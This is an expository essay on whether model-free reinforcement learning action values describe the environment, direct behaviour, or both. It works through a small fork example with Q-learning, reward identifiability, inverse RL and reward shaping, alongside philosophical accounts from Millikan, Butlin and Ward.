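# Do model-free action values merge facts about the environment with goals?

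## What do reinforcement learning agents learn, and what is it to describe or to direct?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon, Go and Atari games, and to control robots. Some of these agents learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. Others are model-free, meaning they have no built-in part that predicts which situation will come next. The classic model-free agent keeps one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of how much reward will follow, and mostly takes the action with the highest number.

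An action value is a number that depends on where the action leads and on what is rewarded once the agent gets there. Where the action leads is a fact about the environment. Whoever set the agent's task decides what is rewarded, so the rewards belong with the goal. Because the action value combines both in one number, it is unclear whether the agent has learned something about the world or about what to do. Answering this requires the basic definitions of reinforcement learning and one distinction from the philosophy of mind.

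### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent and an environment that exchange three signals. A state is the information the agent has about its environment, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The agent responds with an action, and one step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The transition probability P(s′ | s,a) is the chance that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. The theory assumes that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and a problem that meets this assumption is called a Markov decision process. Anything that supplies these probabilities, whether a programmer wrote it or an agent learned it, is called a transition model, or world model.

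The goal enters through the reward. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that all we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals. Within the theory, designers state what they want by choosing what to reward. A maze runner might get −1 for every step in the maze. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

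Sutton and Barto count the reward as part of the environment, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Contrasting facts about the environment with goals therefore means separating transitions from rewards within what they call the environment.

### Returns and values at a fork

In a very small example environment, an agent starts at a fork, S, where it can go left to room A or right to room B. Neither move gives a reward. The only possible action in each room is to leave, which ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Leaving A gives a reward of 10, and leaving B gives a reward of 5.

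The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent receives from some moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, going left gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

In Murphy's account, the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when an interaction could go on forever, and it favours rewards that come sooner. One can also read it as an assumption that the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. The choice of γ affects behaviour. Murphy's example is a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, where only the lower exit gives a reward, of 1. With γ at 0.9, heading for that exit has a value of 1 from the nearest cell, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from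 the farthest. With γ at 1, both directions from the middle cell have a value of 1, since the agent can always turn round later, so the values don't help it choose. With γ at 0, an agent at the fork would have no reason to prefer left to right, because neither move brings an immediate reward.

A policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onward, which is the average of the action values in s, weighted by the probability of each action under the policy. At the fork, Q(S,left) = 9 and Q(S,right) = 4.5. An agent that flips a coin at S has V(S) = 6.75, and one that always goes left has V(S) = 9.

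The two action values at the fork hold for every policy, because the agent has no choices left after the first move. In general, though, an action value depends on what the agent will do later. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid that has a cliff along its lower edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. They used two learning rules, with the same grid and rewards, to train agents that moved at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning estimates values assuming the agent will act optimally from the next step on, and agents trained with it came to favour the short path along the edge. Sarsa estimates values for the policy the agent actually follows, including its random moves, and agents trained with it came to favour a longer path away from the cliff.

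### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

Nobody has to add up whole futures to find an action value. The value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, averaged over the situations it might lead to. This is the Bellman equation. For an agent that acts for the best from the next step on, it reads:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

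R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in each of them. For any other policy, the average of the next action values under that policy replaces the maximum. The equation combines the transition probabilities and rewards, which are separate terms on the right-hand side, into a single number on the left.

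An agent that knew P and R could solve this equation directly. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, needs neither. After each step the agent has a state, an action, a reward r and a next state, and it changes one entry in its table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the table's estimate for the next state. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

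Suppose the table starts with zeros everywhere and η is 1. On its first run the agent goes left, receives nothing, and finds that the entry for leaving A is still 0, so Q(S,left) stays at 0. It then leaves A and receives 10, so Q(A,leave) becomes 10. On the second run it goes left again, and the update sets Q(S,left) to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent uses the fact that left led to A to compute the 9, but plain Q-learning then discards the experience and keeps only the 9. According to Murphy, such a table provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

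Tables stop working when there are too many states to list. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which became famous in 2015 for outperforming people at various Atari games, replaced the table with a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a value for each action. Training adjusts the network to shrink the square of the same gap. All the states share the network's weights, so no state has a separate entry that one could look up.

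### Other kinds of agent

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides reinforcement learning into model-free and model-based methods, then divides the model-free methods by how they represent the policy. In value-based methods such as Q-learning, the policy is implicit in the action values. An agent that stores 9 for going left and 4.5 for the other action goes left because 9 is larger. Policy optimisation methods represent the policy explicitly and adjust it to raise the expected return.

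The most common of these are policy-gradient methods. Let p be the probability of going left at the fork. The expected return is 9p + 4.5(1 − p), or 4.5 + 4.5p, which rises steadily with p, so training pushes p toward 1. The trained agent has a strong tendency to go left, but it need not store 9 or 4.5 anywhere. The drawback is noise, because the agent must estimate that slope from a limited number of runs, and estimates from different runs can vary widely.

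Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). While the actor still chooses left and right equally often at S, the critic's estimate settles near 6.75. A run to the left then returns 2.25 more than the estimate and a run to the right 2.25 less, so the actor shifts toward the left. Actor-critic agents are model-free because neither part predicts the next state.

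A model-based agent learns the transitions and rewards themselves, for example, that left leads to A, right leads to B, leaving A gives a reward of 10, and leaving B gives a reward of 5. It works out what to do by solving the Bellman equation on the learned model or by searching ahead from the current state. Murphy's practical reason for using a model is that model-free agents may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, and real-world interactions can be expensive.

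An agent without a model can still show foresight. Sutton and Barto describe a tic-tac-toe program that keeps one number for each board position, its estimate of the chance of winning from there. Undecided positions start at 0.5, and as it plays, the program moves each position's number a little toward the number of the position that followed. It has no model of its opponent and does not search through sequences of future moves, yet it learns to set multi-move traps for a shortsighted opponent. Anything it has learned about the opponent's habits is stored in its estimates of the chance of winning.

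### Three environments with the same 9

Two variants of the fork change only what lies behind the left-hand door. In the gamble, going left leads to A half the time and to an empty room otherwise. Leaving the empty room gives no reward, and leaving A gives a reward of 20 to compensate. In the twin, going left always leads to a different room, C, and leaving C gives a reward of 10.

| Environment | Where left leads | What leaving pays | Q(S,left) |
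|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | A | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Gamble | A or an empty room, equally often | 20 from A, 0 from the empty room | 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0) = 9 |
| Twin | C | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Q(S,left) is 9 and Q(S,right) is 4.5 in all three cases, so a trained value-based agent goes left in each. In the gamble, going left returns either 18 or nothing. With a step size of 1, the agent's estimate would keep jumping between 18 and 0, but a small step size brings it close to the average of 9. Other parts of the table differ. Q(A,leave) is 20 in the gamble and 10 in the original fork, and only the twin has a room C that the agent visits.

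### Describing and directing

Philosophers can distinguish a statement of fact from an instruction without relying on the wording. Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) takes this method from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. Suppose the list reads "milk, eggs, tea" but the bag holds only milk and eggs. If it is a shopping list, the mistake is in what the shopper bought, and the shopper should go back for tea. If it is an inventory of the purchases, the mistake is in the list, and the shopper should cross out the tea. Millikan calls the shopping list a directive representation, which can be satisfied or unsatisfied, and the inventory a descriptive one, which can be true or false.

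Millikan's full definitions rest on function. The proper function of a thing is, roughly, what things of its kind have done that explains why there are still more of them. They may do it only rarely. The eyeblink reflex often fires needlessly, but it survives because it sometimes keeps something out of the eye. A representation is directive when its proper function is to guide its user into bringing about the condition it represents. Desires are directive in this sense even if most of them are never fulfilled. Millikan defines descriptive representations by what must be true for their users to succeed in the normal way. My belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help me stay dry, in the way beliefs normally help, only if the umbrella is there.

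Millikan proposes that some representations are descriptive and directive at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. Her simplest case is the call a hen makes to her brood when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has the directive content "come here now and eat". It benefits them only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content "here's food now". The call is therefore false if there is no food, and unsatisfied if the chicks stay where they are.

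Millikan denies that such a call is just a description and an instruction joined together. A creature with separate beliefs and desires has to combine them, by reasoning from "there is food over there" and "I want to eat" to a movement. She assumes that chicks do not reason this way and that the call leads directly to action. She takes pushmi-pullyu representations to be more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives, because an animal must combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure directive with facts, before it can use either. Storing information for which one has no present use also takes more machinery than following a call.

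How an animal uses a representation matters as much as what the representation looks like. There is some evidence that honeybees keep an inner map of their surroundings, and that another bee's dance leads them to mark the nectar's location on it. Millikan argues that this mark, though it seems purely descriptive, is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation if the only thing a bee ever does with it is fly to the spot and collect the nectar.

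We can examine the 9 at the fork in the same way. Sutton and Barto call values "predictions of rewards" and also write that agents choose actions based on values. If going left turned out to return 6 on average, Q-learning would lower the 9 toward 6, much as a shopper corrects an inventory. But the agent also uses the number to choose between two doors, and it goes left because the left door's value is 9 and the right door's is 4.5. Is the 9 a fact about the fork, an instruction to go left, or both?

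## How does one action value combine the environment and the reward?

Going left at the fork has a value of 9, which is 0.9 times 10. The 10 is the reward for leaving room A. The 0.9 comes from the environment and the discount factor, because an agent that goes left is certain to be in A one step later, and a visit one step away counts for 0.9 of a visit now. Every action value is a sum of products like this one.

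### Visits times rewards

An action value is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the expected reward at each step depends only on the agent's state and action at that moment. We can therefore group the sum by place instead of by time. Take a state x and an action u. For each number of steps t, multiply the probability that the agent will be in x and take u by γᵗ, then add up the results. The total, M(s,a; x,u), is the discounted occupancy of that state and action, meaning the expected number of future visits, with later visits counting for less. The action value is then

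Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a; x,u) R(x,u)

with the sum running over every pair of a state and an action. Mathematicians call this the inner product of the occupancies and the rewards.

For going left at the fork, the occupancy is 1 for the move itself, which happens now, 0.9 for leaving A, and 0 for everything else. The action value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the gamble, left leads to A or to an empty room with equal probability, so each room has an occupancy of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The action value is 0.45 × 20 + 0.45 × 0, which is again 9.

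The formula separates the facts in M from the goal in R only if the policy is held fixed, because M also depends on the policy. With a fixed policy, changing the rewards leaves M the same, so doubling every reward doubles Q. Q-learning, however, estimates values for the optimal policy, which depends on the rewards. Suppose a corridor leads to the fork and the reward for leaving B rises from 5 to 20. The optimal policy now turns right, so the occupancy of A from the corridor drops to zero. The change in reward has altered the weights in M, even though the transitions are the same.

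### Different factors with the same product

Many pairs of factors give 9. Room A could come up one time in ten and give a reward of 100, since 0.09 × 100 = 9. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone with two paths and a discount factor of 0.95. One path ends at a treasure chest worth 4 points, so its value is 0.95⁴ × 4 = 3.26. The other has four coins along the way worth 1 point each, so its value is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52. The two values are similar, and neither shows whether its path has a single large reward or several small ones.

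Their remedy is to retrain the agent's network to output a list of expected rewards, one for each of the next N steps, plus a last entry for all later rewards. The list adds up to the ordinary action value, but the list can't be recovered from that value. Towers and colleagues retrained DQN agents for Atari games in this way with little loss in performance. The list shows when to expect rewards, but not where the agent will be. For going left, it would be 0, then 9, in the fork, the gamble and the twin, because the average reward at the second step is 10 in all three.

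### A whole table fits any transition model

One might hope for more from a complete table of action values. The gamble's table, after all, has 20 for leaving A where the fork's has 10. But a complete table is compatible with every possible transition model, as long as the rewards are free to vary. Take any table Q and any transition model P′ for the same states and actions, and define new rewards by

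R′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P′(s′ | s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation for an environment with transitions P′ and rewards R′. With γ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so Q is the table of optimal action values for that environment, even if P′ is very different from the transitions in the agent's training environment.

Suppose someone swaps the doors at the fork, so that left leads to B and right leads to A. Leaving A still gives a reward of 10, and leaving B still gives 5. The formula then sets the reward for going left at 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for going right at 4.5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.5. With these rewards, going left still has the higher action value, 9 compared with 4.5, even though going right now leads to the better room.

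| | Original fork | Doors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Left leads to | A | B |
| Reward for going left | 0 | 4.5 |
| Reward for going right | 0 | −4.5 |
| Q(S,left) | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Q(S,right) | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | −4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 |

The left-hand door could also be a fake that returns the agent to S. The formula then gives a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 for each attempt, and an agent that tries the door forever collects a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Q-learning would arrive at the same table in each of these environments, and the trained agent would go left in all of them.

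Q alone therefore doesn't constrain the transition model. The table's entries show which states and actions exist, but not which state follows which. We can call such a quantity fused, because it depends on both the environment and the reward, and we can't recover either one from it alone. A factored agent would represent the environment and the reward separately.

Rewards like 4.5 and −4.5 look contrived. In a large maze, a transition model picked at random would need a different odd reward for almost every move, and an observer who expects rewards to be rare and simple would reject that model. That seems a reasonable way to choose between explanations, but it relies on an expectation that isn't in the table. An observer who already knows the rewards can often work out the transitions, which *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves for several kinds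 of environment.

### Known transitions fix the reward

The same formula recovers the true rewards when we use the true transitions. At the original fork, it gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for going left and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 for going right. The rewards for leaving the rooms are 10 and 5, since nothing follows them. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) writes the general relation for a fixed policy in matrix form as r = (I − γP^π)Q, where P^π holds the transition probabilities under the policy. For that policy, reward functions and Q-functions therefore correspond one to one.

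When the reward can also depend on where the agent lands, Q determines only the average reward for each action, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose that going left in the gamble also brings 1,000 if the agent lands in A and −1,000 if it lands in the empty room. These extra rewards cancel on average, so Q stays the same. If someone later repairs the door so that it always leads to A, going left brings an extra 1,000. Skalse and colleagues show that a difference like this can arise wherever the transitions change, and that it can be of any size. A reward function recovered from Q in one environment may therefore be badly wrong in another.

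Inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour, relies on this route from values to rewards. Many earlier methods trained a reward function and a policy against each other, which tends to be unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains a single Q-function and derives both from it. The policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), so at the fork it would go left about 98.9% of the time. The implied reward for a step is Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) is a smoothed maximum of the action values in s′, computed as the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Training raises the implied reward on the expert's moves while holding down the values of the starting states, and a penalty keeps the rewards from growing too large.

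On Hopper, a simulated robot control task, the method matched the expert's score after a single demonstration. The rewards Garg and colleagues recovered there had a 0.99 correlation with the true ones. To recover them, the researchers needed the next state for each step, which they could sample from the environment or take from a model of it. The recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which the researchers list as a limitation. In the fork, for example, an observer who wrongly believed that someone had swapped the doors would subtract the wrong room's value and recover 4.5 and −4.5.

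*Inverse Preference Learning* uses the same subtraction in place of a reward function when learning from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) first estimates the values, then trains a separate reward network on the differences.

### Reward shaping changes the values but not the best policy

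Designers sometimes add extra rewards to help an agent learn, but these can teach it the wrong thing, as when a chess program learns to capture pieces at the expense of winning. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is 0 at the end of an episode. Each move from s to s′ then adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

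Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Shaping therefore lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and leaves their order unchanged.

At the fork, let each state's potential be the best value available there: 9 for S, 10 for A and 5 for B. Going left now gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and going right gives 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5. Leaving either room gives 0. The action values at S change from 9 to 0 for left and from 4.5 to −4.5 for right. Left is still better by the same margin, but an agent that tries the right-hand door now receives the lower reward immediately instead of a step later.

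Swapping the doors changed the environment but not the table, whereas shaping changes the table but not the transitions or the best policy. An observer who sees only behaviour therefore knows even less than one who has Q. An agent that goes left 98.9% of the time under IQ-Learn's rule must have a gap of 4.5 between its two values, but the values could be 9 and 4.5, or 0 and −4.5, or 109 and 104.5. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves this more generally for policies that, like this one, give every action some chance. Even with known transitions, any state values are compatible with the observed policy, and each choice of state values has its own reward function. IQ-Learn chooses among them by penalising large rewards.

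In language models, the transitions are known. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with the token added. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats a model fine-tuned on demonstrations as an IQ-Learn-style agent with γ = 1. The log-probability it gives a token then equals r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s), which is a shaped reward with V as the potential. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a language model's raw scores for the next token as Q-values. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so at the start of training the scores can have the right differences between tokens and still be far off as Q-values.

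### Recording expected outcomes during training

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain a reinforcement learning agent's actions by what it expected them to lead to, and asked whether such explanations could be extracted after training. In their counterexample, the agent goes up or down from the start, then up or down again at the next junction. Going the same way twice gives a reward of 2, and switching gives 1. Without discounting, both first moves have a value of 2, so the start also has a value of 2, and nobody can tell from that number which of the two best paths the agent expects to take. Yau et al. prove that explanations after the fact are impossible in any environment with more than one optimal policy.

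The theorem is narrower than it sounds because it depends on the tie and on an observer who looks only at the value of the start. At the upper junction, going up has a value of 2 and going down has a value of 1, so anyone with the full table and a map could work out that an agent whose first move is up will go up again. The original fork has no tie, and a map and the two action values are enough to predict that the agent will end up in A. The swapped doors are better evidence that the expected outcome can't be read from Q, since they involve no tie and leave the whole table unchanged, but they do require an observer who knows neither the transitions nor the rewards.

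Yau and colleagues propose to collect the missing information during training. Alongside Q, they keep a "belief map" H, which holds an estimate of the discounted occupancies for each state and action. Whenever Q-learning updates an entry of Q, they update the matching entry of H:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η [1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a*) − H(s,a)]

Here 1(s,a) is a list with a 1 for the state and action just visited and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is Q-learning with a count of visits in place of the reward.

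With a step size of 1, the first run to the left at the fork adds 1 to H(S,left) for the move itself and nothing for A, because the entry for leaving A is still empty. Multiplying by the rewards gives 0, which matches Q(S,left) at that point. On the second run, H(S,left) gains 0.9 for leaving A, so the product becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, which again matches Q(S,left).

If H and Q both start at zero, multiplying H by the rewards gives exactly Q after every update. The proof is by induction. The two agree at the start, and each update mixes an old entry with a new estimate in the same proportions for both, so if the old entries agree, the new ones do too. The proof requires that H and Q be stored in tables and that the reward depend only on the current state and action. Its first step fails for a neural network, which starts with random weights, so Yau and colleagues support the claim for deep networks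 only with experiments.

The blackjack experiment compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. The poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its belief map put too much weight on going bust. Simulating more games would have shown how often it actually went bust, but not the mistaken expectation it had learned in training. In a taxi game, comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two different routes that were equally good, an example of the tie in the theorem.

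A full belief map takes much more memory than the action values. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Yau and colleagues divided the possible situations into 162 states with two actions each. That makes 324 action values, but the full map has 324 × 324 entries, or 104,976. They say the method suits small problems best, and Towers and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had shown it to work in complex environments. Agents built on a successor representation use their learned occupancies to make decisions, but Yau's agents choose their actions from Q alone, so deleting the map H after training would not change their behavior.

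## Are action values and policies predictions, instructions or both?

An action value depends on both the transitions and the rewards, but that doesn't make it part description and part instruction. A shop's sales forecast depends on how many customers will come and on the prices, which the owner decides, but it is still only a forecast and is wrong if sales turn out differently. A doctor's prescription is an instruction, even though it carries information about the patient's illness, which a pharmacist could often guess from the drug. Something carries information about whatever it varies with, but whether it describes or directs depends on what would count as a mistake and on how it is used.

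Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, allows that a representation may have descriptive content, directive content or both. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, quotes Butlin's definition of directive content as an instruction to the systems that use the representation. In a Q-learning agent, the rule for choosing an action and the rule for updating the table both use the 9 at the fork.

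### The 9 as a prediction

If Q(S,left) = 9 is a prediction, it is accurate when going left returns 9 on average. The instruction then lies in the agent's rule, "take the action with the largest value." A programmer could change "largest" to "smallest" without changing the table. The agent would then go right, but 9 and 4.5 would still be accurate predictions of what each door returns.

Some agents learn their action values before using them. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes Monte Carlo control, in which the agent follows a fixed policy for many runs and records how much reward came after each action in each state. It averages these records to get its action values, and only then switches to the actions with the higher averages. Until then, the averages don't affect what the agent does, so it is hard to see them as instructions.

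Q-learning also corrects errors that don't affect the choice. If left started returning 6, Q-learning would lower the 9 toward 6, even though left is the better door either way. An agent that started with 109 and 104.5 would choose correctly from the beginning, but Q-learning would still lower both numbers as the agent tried each door. These corrections make more sense if the numbers have to match the returns than if they only have to rank left above right.

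The prediction assumes a particular policy. The Q-learning agent on the cliff grid sometimes falls off the edge because of its random moves, so its returns average less than its values, even when those values are accurate for the optimal policy. Anyone checking the values has to know which policy the learning rule assumes.

The 9 predicts an amount of reward. The environment's layout helps to cause that number but isn't part of what it describes. The 9 is just as accurate in the twin, where left leads to C, and in the environment with swapped doors and odd rewards. An agent with only this number can't be wrong about where the left-hand door leads, because the number would be accurate wherever the door led, as long as the return stayed at 9.

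The amount of reward also depends on the agent. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, point out that sugar usually rewards a capuchin monkey but not a cat, and that it is more rewarding to a hungry animal. Two agents with different reward functions could have different action-value tables for the same fork, and both tables could be accurate.

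de Font Reaulx adds a further complication by treating reward signals as evidence of something else, "basic value", which the agent is trying to achieve. The value function is then a long-term expectation of basic value. Suppose a faulty sensor in room B reports a reward of 20 instead of 5, so that Q(S,right) rises to 18. By the textbook definition, 18 is accurate, because the signal is the reward. If the signal is only evidence, 18 is a false prediction based on misleading evidence.

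Even the list of states may not be a neutral description. Standard accounts treat the state representation as descriptive and the reward function as prescriptive. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes instead that both emerge together from the agent's goal. On this view, the goal helps determine what counts as being "at the fork" before the agent has estimated any value there.

### The 9 as an instruction

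Rusanen and colleagues come closest to the opposite view. They study action control, which is deciding what to do next in a changing environment, such as how to grasp a leaf swirling in the wind. They call value estimates "goal-directed representations" and say that their success depends on maximising reward rather than on describing the world correctly. They argue against the assumption that all representations work like the "fly detectors" in a frog's eye, cells that respond to small dark dots moving across its view.

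Unlike a fly detector, a value estimate doesn't need a present stimulus to trigger it. Tomorrow's rain doesn't trigger today's weather forecast either, yet the forecast can be wrong. Rusanen and colleagues also write that value estimates stand in for the total reward the agent can expect, and an agent can misjudge that total. So their account fits a prediction made for a practical purpose at least as well as it fits an instruction.

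If the 9 is an instruction to go left, it must have a strength, because the agent would go right if the other value were 12. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. According to Carruthers (2023), evaluativists hold that valence represents how good or bad something is, as a magnitude, while imperativists hold that it is a command such as "more of this!", which can be stronger or weaker. By analogy, the 9 could be the command "go left!" with a strength of 9, competing against "go right!" with a strength of 4.5.

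Reading action values as instructions explains the choice, but it doesn't explain the Bellman equation. It doesn't tell us why "go left!" at the fork should be exactly 0.9 times as strong as "leave!" in room A. If the values are forecasts, the ratio is easy to explain, because both forecast the same reward from one step apart and so must agree once we allow for the discount.

Julia Haas proposes that minds evaluate states of affairs as better or worse, in addition to representing descriptive facts. On this view, action values need not be either plain facts or commands. The 9 and the 4.5 would represent going left as better than going right. This evaluation could still be wrong by the agent's own reward function, which preserves the main feature of the prediction reading. Unlike a neutral forecast, it also gives the agent a reason to choose left.

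### The 9 as both at once

Millikan developed the idea of pushmi-pullyu representations for cases such as the hen's food call, so applying it to action values is an extension. The 9 would mean something like "go left, for a return of about 9". This reading is right only if the number has the functions of both tracking the return and guiding the choice.

Butlin argues that learning from feedback can give parts of a system functions, much as natural selection does. A part's function is to bring about the effect that caused learning to keep it. Q-learning keeps an entry when it matches the new estimate and changes it when it doesn't. It therefore keeps the 9 for the left-hand door because 9 matches the return, and it would still do so if the right-hand door returned 12 and the agent took the left-hand one only occasionally, to check. A hen's call, by contrast, persists partly because of its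 effect on behaviour, since chicks came to it and ate.

Any directive function for the 9 has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from the designer. Butlin notes that learning methods themselves have functions, which come from evolution or from the people who built them. Engineers give an agent Q-learning so that it will choose good actions. If their purpose counts, the 9 has both a predictive and a directive function, which makes it a pushmi-pullyu representation. If only the training history counts, it is a prediction that the agent uses to choose.

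How a representation is used also matters. Millikan counted the nectar's location on a bee's inner map as a pushmi-pullyu representation if bees only ever use it to fly there. During training, an agent uses action values to update other values as well as to choose actions. For example, the 10 for leaving A goes into the update that sets the value of going left to 9, where it serves only as a forecast. After training, the agent uses its values only to choose actions, so its table fits Millikan's description of the bee's map better than it did during training.

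### When does a state that shapes behaviour represent anything?

Many things shape behaviour without giving instructions. The heart's contractions spread oxygen around the body, but they don't instruct the blood to carry it. When a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, and Ward sees no need to say that the firing represents the command "contract". She calls such things triggers. A trigger reliably produces one behaviour, so an ordinary causal explanation is enough.

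Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Activity in a monkey's premotor cortex, for instance, can lead to grasping with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object. The activity would meet this condition even if the monkey always grasped in the same way, as long as the monkey would adjust when something blocked its arm. Ward also requires that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Without this requirement, the brain activity that keeps a person balanced would represent "throw the ball" whenever the person threw one.

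In a simulated fork, the output "left" only moves the agent through the left-hand door, so it is a trigger by Ward's test. In a walking robot, a separate controller might turn the same output into different leg movements on ice and on carpet. The output could then pass the test, because it would bring about one outcome, getting through the door, in several ways.

This verdict depends on how finely we divide behaviour. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and if those counted as two behaviours, the heart would pass as well. Ward suggests two ways of blocking this result. Which differences matter could depend on the purpose of the explanation, or we could count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the representation treats them as different. She leaves both replies open to further objections. On the first, whether something is a representation depends on the explanation,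 and the second may be circular.

A single action value fails the test more clearly. The entry Q(S,left) can make the agent more or less likely to go left, but it can't get the agent into A by another route. Small changes in it may also have no effect. If Q(S,left) dropped from 9 to 8, an agent that always picks the action with the largest value would still go left. Under IQ-Learn's rule, where the probability of each action depends on the action values, the chance of going left would fall from 98.9% to 97.1%.

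The table as a whole is a better candidate. In a maze, it can send the agent north from one place and east from another, with both routes ending at the exit. An agent placed in an unusual spot will still get out if it learned good values for that spot in training. But it copes much less well with changes to the maze. If someone blocks a corridor, the agent will keep walking into the obstacle until further learning changes the values. The table is also a collection of entries that apply in different places, whereas Ward's premotor activity is a single state that works in different circumstances.

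Ward admits that her account is revisionary, since neuroscientists often attribute directive content to states that would fail her test. It also seems to conflict with the common idea that a signal is an imperative if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a statement if the response varies with the situation. The output "left" would then be a clear imperative and the 9 closer to a statement, because the agent's response to the 9 depends on the other values. Ward replies that philosophers who use this criterion assume that the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. She asks whether a state is a directive representation in the first place, so a number that fails her test can still be a prediction.

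### A goal without a stored instruction

An agent could have a goal even if nothing inside it is an instruction. In Butlin's account, goals depend on how a system learned to behave. A system is an agent and has goals, on this account, if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences such a process, which works to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

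Q-learning qualifies because it passes credit back from a reward to the earlier actions that led to it, as when the reward of 10 for leaving A raises the value of going left. AlexNet, a network that learned to classify images from labelled examples, doesn't qualify. Its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next, so it could not learn to choose an answer for its effect on later images. Monte Carlo control qualifies even though the agent never represents which state an action leads to, because the agent only has to record the rewards that followed.

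On Butlin's view, two networks that behave identically can differ in whether they have a goal. Suppose engineers train a second network to copy a trained agent's recorded choices, so that both go left at every fork. Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because the copy's training took no account of where its choices led. He also holds that a trained agent keeps its goal after its engineers stop the learning. Inspecting the two finished networks might not reveal the difference, since the copy could in principle have exactly the same weights.

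That is a problem for anyone who wants "goal" to mean something that predicts behaviour, since the copy would pursue the exit of a maze as reliably as the original. Butlin uses his definition to say which standards of success apply to a system, not to predict its behaviour, and he says explicitly that his paper is not about representation. But his definition does let us say that the agent has the goal of collecting reward without calling the 9 an instruction.

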